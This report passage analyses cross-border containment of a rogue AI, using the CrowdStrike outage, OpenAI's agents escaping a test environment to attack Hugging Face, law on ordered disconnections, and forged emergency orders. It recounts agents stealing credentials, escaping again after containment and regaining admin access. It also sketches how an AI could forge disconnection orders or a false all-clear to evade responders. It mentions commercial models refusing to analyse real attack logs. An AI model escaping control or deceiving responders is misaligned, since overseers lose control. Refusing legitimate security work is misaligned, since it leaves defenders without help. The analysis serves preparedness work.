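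Some customers recovered much more slowly than others. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its disruption continued long after other US airlines had returned to normal, partly because its system for assigning crews couldn't catch up. Fortune (2024) reported that the airline put its losses at more than $500 million.

The CrowdStrike outage was easy to contain because one company controlled the source of the harm, but recovery was hard because the damage was spread across thousands of organizations and the crashes cut the connections their staff would normally use for repairs. If responders cut networks to contain an AI, staff would likewise have to work on site to repair every infected server that was disconnected.

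CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. It has since promised to release such files in stages, so that a bad one crashes only a few machines. This is a sensible change, but it slows the response to an emergency. Microsoft needed three hours to add signatures for FoxBlade, and a company that first tests each signature on a small group of customers will take longer to protect everyone else. A company facing a self-copying AI would be tempted to skip the stages and send everyone a hurried file, which would put the same 8.5 million machines at risk.

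### What governments and scammers did

No government could have withdrawn the file sooner than CrowdStrike did. Officials mostly helped people cope with the consequences. Australia and Britain held emergency meetings on the first day. In Alaska, where many emergency call centers had lost service, state troopers published alternative numbers. Governments also had to fix their own crashed computers.

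Officials' warnings about scams were probably more valuable. CISA reported on July 19 that criminals were already using the outage for phishing, and Australian officials warned about websites offering fake repairs. One fake CrowdStrike fix came with instructions in Spanish and gave attackers remote control of the computer. Another file was a copy of Microsoft's repair guide with a password stealer hidden inside. Hackers sympathetic to Iran sent Israeli organizations a fake update that erased their data.

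The scams were plausible because the real advice was odd too. CrowdStrike was telling people to start their computers in a special mode and delete part of their security software, as an attacker might. A little over four hours after the company withdrew the file, its chief executive said publicly that the outage wasn't an attack. Until then, anyone without access to CrowdStrike's customer site had little official information to check strangers' messages against.

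The official reviews came after most of the repairs. CrowdStrike met government officials and other security companies at Microsoft's headquarters on September 10 to discuss how to prevent a repeat. Later that month, a US House subcommittee questioned one of its executives. In October, Britain's financial regulator published lessons for banks and other firms, mostly about knowing in advance which systems matter most and which suppliers they depend on. Following that advice would shorten the days of repair, but only CrowdStrike could have shortened the 78 minutes it took to withdraw the faulty update.

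### Hugging Face: two investigations of one attack

The Hugging Face intrusion was harder to deal with because Hugging Face didn't know who was attacking it, and OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, didn't know it was happening. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software when the agents running on them found flaws in the test environment and got out onto the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, 2026. The research groups METR and Redwood Research counted about 700 agents in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

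| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | Agents break into its production systems | Has no idea that its agents are responsible |
| 16 | Discloses the attack, with the attacker unknown | Learns of the attack from the disclosure |
| 17 | Receives OpenAI's inquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | | Gets an alert at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping tests at 17:37 |
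| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced stolen credentials | Connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The dates come from the two companies. The only real disagreement is over the date of OpenAI's first contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gave July 16, based on a talk by OpenAI staff, but OpenAI's later technical report gives July 17.

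Hugging Face responded well once it detected the intrusion. It ended the attack two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the machines they had taken over and replaced stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The cleanup was large for such a short attack. SANS's *SEC536* reports that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

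Hugging Face didn't publish the exact time it detected the intrusion. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, so its alarm setup may have delayed its response by some hours. It has since changed its alarms so that a serious alert would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys. It first tried commercial AI models, but they refused to process the logs, which were full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished in hours a job that would normally have taken days. Most national response teams could not improvise like this in the middle of the night, so they would need to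 choose and test a model beforehand.

Hugging Face reported the attack to local police before it knew whose agents were involved (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). According to OpenAI, the two companies worked that out themselves. At the end of July, it was still unclear whether or when anyone had told the FBI. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

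### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI after detecting unusual requests in its own research systems, which the agents had gone back to attacking. The alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, OpenAI might have taken even longer to realize what they had done.

Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, the agents took full control of a machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At the replication rate in Palisade's test, one copy would have become about 70 in that time.

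OpenAI also started revoking the credentials the agents had obtained. On July 20 its staff found some that belonged to Hugging Face and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its systems, and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI realized only then that both companies were investigating the same agents.

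OpenAI and Hugging Face had spoken three days earlier, but OpenAI was asking as a worried customer. If they had compared technical evidence then, someone might have recognized the server's name, though OpenAI had no reason yet to suspect itself and Hugging Face may not have found the name by July 17. Exchanging such details would still have taken little effort, and companies could agree to do it routinely after any serious attack, whether or not they think they are involved.

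OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent on the internet when it wasn't supposed to be. On June 27, a security alert led responders to agents that were communicating without authorization, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. The alert that finally led to the test being stopped came 22 days later. Since OpenAI's tools had detected a problem in June, the delay came from people underestimating it.

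The company contained the agents once, on July 5, by taking the system they had compromised offline, canceling their credentials and blocking the flaws it knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. A network operator who blocks a worm can usually expect the block to hold until someone rewrites the worm, but these agents looked for another way out by themselves and found one within about a day.

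Shutting down the model completely took longer than stopping the tests. By July 23, OpenAI had locked up the files and reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found one more version still running, even though a single company owned all the machines. During the cleanup, it also learned that agents running on a different model had found material left behind by the first group and used it to regain administrator access. Responders in the twenty-country case would have to find such material on other people's servers, where they might have no right to look.

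OpenAI has since promised to define which warning signs require escalation and who may pause or end a test, which should help with decisions like the one on June 27. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had initially treated the incident mainly as a security problem. A standard security checklist may be poorly suited to investigating why hundreds of agents have started working together.

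This was still an easy case in one important respect, because OpenAI, like Anthropic in 2025, could cut off the agents without outside help. Both companies were also American and willing to talk, but the connection still took a week to make after the attack ended.

### Were the November outages linked?

From November 11 to 17, 2026, officials had to decide whether a string of failures was one emergency or several accidents. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the failures by date. Microsoft's email and office services went down on November 11. On November 13, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. On November 16, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had an outage. Apple,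 Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages on November 17.

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies agreed, and several identified a specific fault. Microsoft, for example, traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. Finding a specific fault is stronger evidence than not having found an attacker, because an attack can go undetected. On July 12, for example, OpenAI could honestly have said that it had no sign of its agents attacking anyone.

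Seven outages in seven days could have been a coincidence, and the number alone couldn't show whether it was. If outages big enough to make the news happen independently, at an average of two a week, the chance of seven or more in a given week is about 0.5%, or roughly once every four years. At an average of three a week, the chance is about 3%, or once every seven months. Reporters also look harder for outages during a bad week, and problems signing in to Marriott's website might not have made the list in a quieter one.

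Outages can also share a cause when there is no attacker. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organizations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, didn't restart properly after this work. An official who asks only whether the failures are a coordinated attack could miss a shared cause like this, which needs a different response, such as slowing the repairs or testing them first.

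On November 24, news outlets also reported a real attack, in which someone had broken into an unclassified CIA system, though nobody had connected it to the outages. In an actual AI emergency, officials would have to pick out the relevant incidents from a similar mixture of bugs, bad updates and ordinary break-ins.

They would also have to deal with a nervous public. Mathis (2026) reported in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the outages set off panic buying. If a government had mistaken the outages for the work of a rogue AI and started disconnecting networks, it would have caused a real emergency on top of the accidents.

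### What the three incidents have in common

| | CrowdStrike | Hugging Face | November outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew the cause | CrowdStrike, quickly | Nobody had the full picture until July 20 | Each organization, for its own outage |
| Who could stop it | CrowdStrike alone | Each company, on its own systems | Each organization separately |
| Was anyone resisting? | No | Yes, the agents kept finding new ways in | No sign of it |
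| Time to stop it | 78 minutes | Two days at Hugging Face after detection; over five hours at OpenAI to start stopping tests after the July 19 alert | Over four hours for the grounded flights |
| Time to recover | Almost 11 days to reach 99% | At least until July 29 to shut down the last version of the model | Varied; airlines needed longer than the four hours |

Knowing the cause seems to have mattered more than having the power to stop it. OpenAI could end its tests at any time, just as CrowdStrike could withdraw its file, but OpenAI didn't know it needed to. A playbook for who may disconnect what might have helped on June 27, when people had the evidence and had to decide what it meant, but it would not have helped OpenAI on July 12.

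Stopping the harm also caused little disruption in these cases. CrowdStrike's customers lost nothing when the company withdrew a broken file, and OpenAI lost some research time when it ended its tests. Nobody had to shut down one essential service to protect another. The people who made the decisions could also carry them out on their own systems, so no carrier had to obey a foreign government and no government had to trust a rival's evidence. The response times in these incidents are therefore an optimistic guide to how fast a joint containment action could be.

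In the twenty-country case, responders might take as long to identify the AI as OpenAI did, and then have to clean up machines as widely scattered as those in the CrowdStrike outage. The cleanup could also be harder than in July 2024, when the people repairing the machines knew which file to delete.

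## Conflicting laws and liability for companies that act on foreign requests

A company that disconnects someone else's network for a foreign government has much less legal protection than OpenAI and CrowdStrike had when they acted on their own systems.

Suppose a US agency believes that the AI in the twenty-country case has taken over hundreds of servers at a hosting company in Singapore, which buys its connection to Europe from a carrier in Frankfurt. At 2 a.m. German time, the agency asks the carrier to disconnect the hosting company's whole network within the hour. Thousands of other customers use that network, including clinics and online shops. The carrier's engineer could disconnect it in minutes, but its lawyer would probably need most of the hour to review the request.

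### Who can order the disconnection

A US agency can't order a German carrier to act, because it has no authority over the carrier's equipment in Germany. It can only send a request, which the carrier would first have to verify. If the carrier had an American subsidiary, US officials could pressure the subsidiary, but its staff might not control the routers in Frankfurt.

German authorities have more power. Besides their general powers under NIS2, a 2021 law allowed the BSI, the national cybersecurity agency, to order telecommunications companies to block harmful traffic when there was a specific and serious danger. The BSI needed the telecommunications regulator's agreement, and the power covered only companies with more than 100,000 customers. A wholesale carrier can carry traffic for millions of people but have only a few hundred networks as customers, so the Frankfurt carrier might fall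 below that threshold.

Singapore's government is better placed than either. Its Cybersecurity Act lets a minister direct people and organizations to take measures against serious and imminent threats to essential services or national security. The hosting company could then switch off the infected servers and leave the clinics running, whereas the clinics would lose service if the carrier in Frankfurt dropped the whole network. It would also be morning in Singapore. The US agency would often do better to call there first, provided somebody answers and agrees.

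A carrier can choose to act without an order from anyone with authority over it, but this is its riskiest legal position. A German court would probably accept a valid German order as a defense. Without one, the court would probably treat the disconnection as the carrier's own decision.

### Most fast procedures only obtain data

Governments have spent years speeding up requests to companies in other countries, but nearly all of that work has gone into collecting evidence of crimes.

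| Procedure | What it provides | Emergency deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act | Data that companies under US jurisdiction control, even abroad | None in the Act | In force since 2018 |
| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Subscriber and traffic data, and emergency help between governments | No fixed number of hours | Not in force; one ratification short |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Orders to hand over or preserve data | 8 hours | Applies since August 18, except in Denmark |
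| UN cybercrime convention | Preservation and sharing of electronic evidence | No fixed number of hours | Not in force; needs 40 ratifications |

Under the CLOUD Act, the US agency could get a warrant for emails that an American provider stores in Frankfurt. The Act also permits agreements that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies. The United States has such agreements with Britain and Australia. Neither the warrant nor these agreements allow the agency to disconnect a customer.

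The Second Protocol would let investigators ask foreign companies directly for subscriber information, such as the name and payment details behind an account. In April 2026, Costa Rica became the fourth country to ratify it, according to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026). The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and 52 countries have signed it.

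The EU's new system is the fastest. Companies normally have ten days to produce data, or eight hours in an emergency. They can also be ordered to preserve data for up to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* (2026). But at the pace of Palisade's test, one copy would become nearly 500 in eight hours. The system also applies to domain name and address services, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* (2026).

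A judicial authority must issue or approve each order, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), and the eight-hour deadline starts only when the company receives it. A situation counts as an emergency only if it poses an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, directly or through damage to critical infrastructure, so an AI that had so far only copied itself might not qualify.

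The US agency couldn't use this system, because only authorities in participating EU countries can issue the orders. ComplexDiscovery reported that, shortly before the start date, conflicts between EU and US rules were still unresolved and most EU countries hadn't finished writing the accompanying directive into national law.

That directive requires companies serving EU customers to name a representative in the EU to receive orders, and to give that representative the authority and resources to comply (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). A similar rule for carriers would suit containment, since a foreign agency would at least know where to send a disconnection request.

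The UN convention could eventually reach countries that have stayed out of the Budapest Convention. India, for example, signed the UN convention on September 25, 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Even a fortieth ratification in early December 2026 would therefore not have brought it into force until March 2027.

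The data could still help responders find more copies. If a subscriber record showed which stolen card had paid for a server, other cloud companies could look for accounts that used the same card. But responders would need someone's authority to disconnect any copies they found.

### Laws that could forbid it

German criminal law makes it an offense for telecommunications staff to suppress customers' messages without authorization. In 2005 a court in Karlsruhe held that a university might have committed this offense by filtering out a former employee's emails, though it accepted that blocking could be justified if, for example, an email carried a virus. It is unclear whether an engineer who cut off an entire network would be committing the offense.

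EU net neutrality rules let internet providers block traffic when EU or national law requires it, or when blocking is necessary to protect the security of a network or its users' equipment. A foreign agency's request alone isn't enough. But the rules protect people who use public internet services, so they may not apply to a contract between two networks.

Data protection law would matter if the agency also asked for information. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, a foreign court or agency's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although the company may have another legal ground for sending the data. The carrier can disconnect a network without sending anyone's data abroad, but the agency would probably also want the IP address of every machine that had contacted the infected servers, and such addresses often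 count as personal data. Sending these logs to Washington could therefore be illegal even if disconnecting the network was lawful. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Another Chinese law forbids helping foreign governments carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organizations, who can sue for damages in Chinese courts.

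If the hosting company belonged to a Chinese firm and the carrier had an office in Shanghai, the carrier could face such a lawsuit. An emergency block on a self-copying AI wouldn't obviously be discriminatory, but it would look more discriminatory if the United States had imposed sanctions on the parent firm a month earlier.

### If the alarm was false

Suppose the agency realizes by noon that the suspicious traffic was a large company moving its backups. The hosting company has been cut off from much of Europe for nine hours. It may have to refund its customers, and it can sue the carrier for breach of contract.

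Those customers might also sue the carrier, although they have no contract with it. German courts have long been reluctant to compensate businesses for purely financial losses when, for example, a builder cuts the power cable that supplies them. Courts elsewhere may be more generous, and a clinic in Jakarta would probably sue in its local court first.

The carrier's first defense would be its contract. Carriers commonly reserve the right to suspend a customer who endangers their network, and they limit what they owe for an outage. Such a suspension clause might not cover this case, because the AI's copies might be harming others but not the carrier, and the backups were harming nobody. German law also doesn't let companies exclude liability in advance for intentional wrongdoing. The carrier disconnected the network on purpose, so it would have to argue that it honestly believed it was entitled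 to do so. A clause allowing suspension on a credible emergency request would strengthen its position.

The liability section of the 2015 American information-sharing law bars lawsuits over monitoring computer systems and over sharing or receiving warnings and defensive measures, but it doesn't mention disconnecting a customer (United States Code, *Protection from liability*, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists "implementing protective actions" among the protected activities, but that isn't in the liability section. An American company could therefore warn the Frankfurt carrier about the servers with some protection, but the carrier would have none for acting on the warning. A court in Singapore wouldn't have to apply the American protections.

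Even this limited protection has been unreliable. After the six-week lapse in autumn 2025, Congress renewed the law only until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again until President Trump signed another extension on February 3 (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension was retroactive to the original expiration. That helped companies that had kept sharing, but a lawyer giving advice during a lapse couldn't have counted on it.

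A stopgap funding law extended the cyber information-sharing law to December 11, 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal. The House had included one in its annual defense bill but the Senate had not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wanted limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to protect free speech in return for his support.

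The constitution of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, gives governments much more freedom. Article 34 lets them cut off private communications that appear dangerous to national security or contrary to their laws, public order or decency. Article 35 lets them suspend international service, including traffic in transit, if they immediately notify the other member countries. Under Article 36, they accept no responsibility toward users, particularly for damages. Germany could rely on these articles if it ordered the carrier to stop the Singapore traffic. The United States couldn't use them to direct a carrier in Germany. Article 36 protects governments, so a carrier that acted without an order would struggle to rely on it.

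Governments can also plead necessity when they break an international obligation in an emergency. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out strict conditions for this plea in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the country to which the obligation is owed. A government can't use the plea if it helped cause the situation, and it may still owe compensation if the plea succeeds.

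The United States might plead necessity if it broke into the Singapore servers itself. The plea would probably fail if Singapore had been willing and able to disconnect them. If the AI had escaped from an American laboratory, other governments might also oppose the plea by arguing that weak US regulation had contributed to the emergency. The Frankfurt carrier couldn't use the necessity plea against the hosting company's claim, because the plea is part of the law between states.

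The risk of liability could make the carrier far too cautious. Suppose disconnecting would prevent the harm from a real attack, but the carrier would owe €10 million if the alarm were false. If it ignored a real alarm, it would lose €1 million. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, disconnecting makes financial sense for the carrier only when p × €1 million is greater than (1 − p) × €10 million, which requires p to be above about 91%. If ignoring a real alarm would cost everyone else €1 billion, disconnecting is worthwhile for society whenever p is above about 1%.

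The amounts are invented, but any carrier that pays for its false alarms while other people suffer from its missed ones faces this kind of gap. Legal immunity, which some proposals for AI emergencies include, would remove the carrier's €10 million risk and leave the hosting company with the loss. If the government that raised the alarm covered the loss instead, both companies would have some protection, and officials would have a reason to check their evidence before calling.

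### Ukraine's request and the carriers that left

The best-known cross-border request to disconnect part of the internet came on February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian domain endings, help cancel the certificates that secure websites under them, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St. Petersburg. He argued that this would limit propaganda and push people toward reliable information elsewhere. He also asked RIPE NCC, the IP address registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to take back all its Russian members' addresses.

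ICANN refused Ukraine's request within two days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and existed to keep the internet working, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*.

RIPE NCC (2022) refused on March 10. It had no mandate to withdraw the addresses and couldn't do so on its own under Dutch law and its community's policies. It also objected to using address registrations to enforce political outcomes, and doubted that the measure would have much immediate effect on Russian traffic, because each network makes its own routing decisions. It added that deleting the records would make it harder for networks to see where traffic came from and decide what to block. That objection applies directly to a rogue AI, since responders would need the same records to find out whose network a copy was on.

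RIPE NCC acts when the law requires it. It reports that by the end of 2025 it had restricted registrations covering about 4.6 million IPv4 addresses to comply with EU sanctions, mostly for holders in Iran. These restrictions stop holders from transferring addresses or getting more, but their existing addresses keep working.

Two American carriers chose differently. Cogent began disconnecting Russian customers on March 4, citing sanctions and the uncertain security situation, and Lumen announced a few days later that it was leaving Russia because of increased security risks there. Neither company needed ICANN's approval, and Russia stayed online through other carriers. The episode is some evidence that a large carrier like the one in Frankfurt will drop foreign networks when it considers the risk serious enough. But Cogent and Lumen had more than an hour to decide, and because they were withdrawing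 from the market, they had less reason to worry about angering customers there.

### Should the internet's operators stay neutral?

Supporters of neutrality worry about the people who would lose access. In a letter to President Biden, the digital rights group Access Now (2022) and other organizations warned that interfering with Russians' internet access would hurt people organizing against the war or trying to report on it. RIPE NCC said that cutting Russia off would suit those who want a less open internet. A registry that granted one government's request would also find it harder to refuse later ones.

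Neutrality is less convincing as a reason to leave a rogue AI connected, because blocking its copies doesn't necessarily favor one country and the AI has no citizens who need to read the news. But the clinics in Singapore would still lose their connection, as they would under sanctions, and a government could call a rival's AI "rogue" to get the rival's network cut off. A rule that operators never disconnect anyone for political reasons therefore helps only if someone can decide which requests are political.

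Bill Woodcock, who runs the internet infrastructure nonprofit Packet Clearing House, and dozens of others proposed a way to decide in *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022). They agreed that nobody should disconnect a whole population, but thought network operators had a duty to consider narrower measures against military and propaganda agencies. The signers included Barry Greene, who later closed NSP-SEC, and the head of DE-CIX, which runs the large exchange in Frankfurt. They assessed Ukraine's requests and two alternatives:

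| Measure | Their view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke Russia's domain endings | Ineffective | Hurts mostly civilians; military networks probably don't depend on foreign DNS |
| Cancel website certificates | Moderately effective against some propaganda sites | The government can obtain replacements |
| Shut down root servers in Russia | No effect | Other servers hold the same list |
| Withdraw addresses | Ineffective alone | The holder can keep using them |
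| Change routing security records | Could work, but too risky | Networks might abandon the security system |
| Share lists of addresses and domains to block | Best option | Precise and voluntary, with tools operators already use |

*The role of Internet governance in sanctions* (Woodcock, 2022) recommended a small body, about the size of NSP-SEC, that would decide by consensus which addresses and domains to list. Any network could subscribe to the list and have its equipment automatically block everything on it. Woodcock expected the list to be empty 99% of the time.

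With a list like this, the Frankfurt carrier could block the few hundred infected servers and leave the clinics connected. Its contracts could also warn customers that it follows the list, which would strengthen its defense if one of them sued. But because the carrier chose to subscribe, it might still be liable for blocking a server listed by mistake.

Speed would be harder to achieve. The proposal calls for "due process and consensus," and writing the document alone took ten days and dozens of authors, according to a tweet by Woodcock that DLTJ's *Sanctioning Governments on the Internet* reproduces. To answer within an hour, the body would need a few people on call with permission to decide for everyone else without first reaching consensus.

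By August 2022 a follow-up, the Internet Sanctions Project, was working on a more limited problem. Governments publish the names of sanctioned people and organizations, but operators need the matching addresses and domains in a form their equipment can read. Woodcock said that operators wanted to comply with the law and avoid lawsuits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. A shared list of sanctioned parties would help them do both, but governments would still choose the targets, and the list wouldn't help the carrier in Frankfurt decide how to answer a request that no German authority has backed.

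## Forged emergency orders and how to authenticate real ones

Before the carrier in Frankfurt worries about liability, it has to find out whether the 2 a.m. request really came from a US agency. Criminals have forged emergency requests for years, mostly to get personal data about a company's customers. They have fooled some of the world's largest technology companies, which have full-time staff to review such requests, and the carrier's night engineer may never have seen one.

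### Why emergency requests are easy to forge

US police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get customer data from a company. When somebody's life is in danger, they can send it an emergency data request instead. No judge has to approve the request, and the officer only has to state that someone may be hurt or killed if the company delays.

The United States has about 18,000 police organizations, and any of them can send an emergency request. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that nobody has a validated list of the people allowed to make these requests, and that such a list would change constantly. He thought the system was only as secure as the least secure police email account.

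The volume of emergency requests is also large. Verizon received more than 36,000 in the second half of 2023, nearly 200 a day, and provided records for about 90% of all police demands, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024). A company that refused every request it couldn't verify would sometimes refuse to help find a kidnapped child. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B said that employees who were free to respond quickly had often saved lives (*Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*, South China Morning Post).

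The Frankfurt request has all the same features. It skips the courts, gives the carrier an hour, comes from an agency the engineer has never dealt with, and leaves her responsible if the AI spreads while she checks.

### Requests that fooled large companies

In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged requests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Meta Gave Data to Hackers Who Forged Legal Requests* (2022). Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022) reported that Apple's guidelines said the requesting officer's supervisor "may be contacted." An optional check is easy to skip when the request is urgent. GigaLaw's *Tech Companies Duped Into Providing Personal Info in Fake Legal Requests* reported that Google, Snap, Twitter and Discord had also complied with forged requests. Criminals used some of the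 data to harass and sexually extort minors.

Discord confirmed that a request had come from a real police account, and learned only later that someone had hacked it. Verizon made a more basic mistake when it gave a stalker his victim's address and phone logs. 404 Media reported that he had used an address at ProtonMail, an email service open to anyone. Armed with a knife, he then drove to where he thought the victim lived.

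In November 2024, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* warned that criminals were probably using hacked US and foreign government accounts to send forged emergency data requests. One seller claimed to control accounts from more than 25 countries. PayPal had refused a forged request about child trafficking, even though it included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advised companies to look for altered signatures and for laws that don't fit the sender's country. If they were suspicious, they were to contact the sender and the originating authority, though writing back to the sender won't help if the forger controls the account.

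TechSpot reported that in 2025 Charter Communications, a US internet provider, disclosed a New York gamer's name, home address and phone numbers within minutes of receiving an email from someone posing as a Florida police officer. *Fake Rome prosecutor emails demand hotel guest records* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Italian hotels were receiving forged orders, in the name of the Rome prosecutor's office, to hand over guests' identity documents within twelve hours.

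The Italian orders arrived through PEC, a certified email system that businesses and public bodies use for legally binding messages. CERT-AGID (2026), the response team of Italy's digital agency, had already reported growing abuse of PEC in 2025, and TecnoAndroid put the number of malicious or unwanted campaigns at over 650 in the first half of 2026. Some came from hacked mailboxes and others from mailboxes that criminals had registered.

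The forgers also told the hotels to keep the investigation secret from guests. A demand for secrecy is normally a useful sign of forgery, but a genuine containment order might include one too, because the AI could be reading the carrier's email.

Most of these forgers wanted data. Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent whose company Kodex screens police requests, told KrebsOnSecurity in 2024 that some companies were also worried about forged orders to freeze or seize money. He said an impersonator could start with a freeze order, which doesn't require the recipient to disclose information and makes them feel helpful, and then request the funds later. The same trick could work on a carrier, whose staff might be less careful with a large request after obeying a small, harmless one.

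### A familiar voice is no longer proof

In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. The next month, an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable. An official described the attempts as unsophisticated and unsuccessful. Still, if the United States urgently needed Germany's help, a call from Rubio to the German foreign minister would be a likely way to ask for it.

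Criminals have since automated whole conversations. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* described AI voice agents that posed as Apple support staff and asked theft victims for their passcodes. An AI can make many such calls at once, including to night engineers in whatever language they speak.

Older methods, such as impersonating officials by phone, still work. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, over 100 a day, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. The callers often spoofed an agency's real phone number and used the names of real employees.

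### What a forger could gain in a containment crisis

A forged order could get defenders to cut off their own networks. An AI trying to slow the people chasing it could ask carriers to disconnect a national response team or the servers a security company uses to send updates. It would need a stolen account and a believable story. The account may be easier to get, since OpenAI's agents stole credentials on their own in July 2026.

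A false all-clear could be worth even more to the AI, because carriers would reconnect the infected servers themselves.

A forger could also send so many fake orders that nobody believes the real ones. Scams after the CrowdStrike outage caused some of this confusion by accident. A closer example is from November 2021, when a hacker exploited a coding error on an FBI website to send thousands of people a fake warning about a cyberattack. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the emails came from a real fbi.gov address, so checking the address alone would not have exposed the fake.

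### How much a passed check proves

Suppose only 1 in 100 incoming orders is genuine, and the carrier's check passes 95% of genuine orders and 5% of forged ones. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are genuine and 9,900 are forged. Because forged orders are so much more common, the check passes 495 of them and 95 genuine ones, so only about 16% of the orders that pass are genuine.

Another independent, equally accurate check passes about 90 of the remaining genuine orders and 25 of the forged ones. This raises the chance that a passing order is genuine to about 78%, but the carrier has now refused about 10 of the 100 genuine orders.

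| Checks passed | Chance that the order is genuine | Genuine orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | None |
| One | 16% | 5% |
| Two | 78% | 10% |
| Three | 99% | 14% |

The 1-in-100 figure is invented, and ordinary police requests are much more often genuine. Kodex told KrebsOnSecurity that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it had processed in a year, about 30%, failed a second level of verification. If those 485 were forged and the rest were genuine, an order that passed a single 95% check would be genuine about 98% of the time.

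The ratio of fake to genuine containment orders could be far higher than in the example, because genuine orders would be extremely rare and a forger can send any number of fakes. With ten times as many fakes, an order that passed two checks would be genuine only about 27% of the time.

The checks also have to be independent. Suppose the carrier checks that the order came from a real government account, then emails that account to confirm. A forger who controls the account passes both checks. In that case the second check stops no forgeries but still blocks some genuine orders, so the chance that an order that passes is genuine falls slightly, to about 15%.

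The more carriers that have to act, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse a genuine order. If 20 carriers each apply two checks and each has a 0.9025 chance of accepting a genuine order, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.9025^20, or about 13%. The chance that at least 16 accept it is about 96%. A plan that still works when a few carriers refuse can therefore use much stricter checks than one that needs every carrier.

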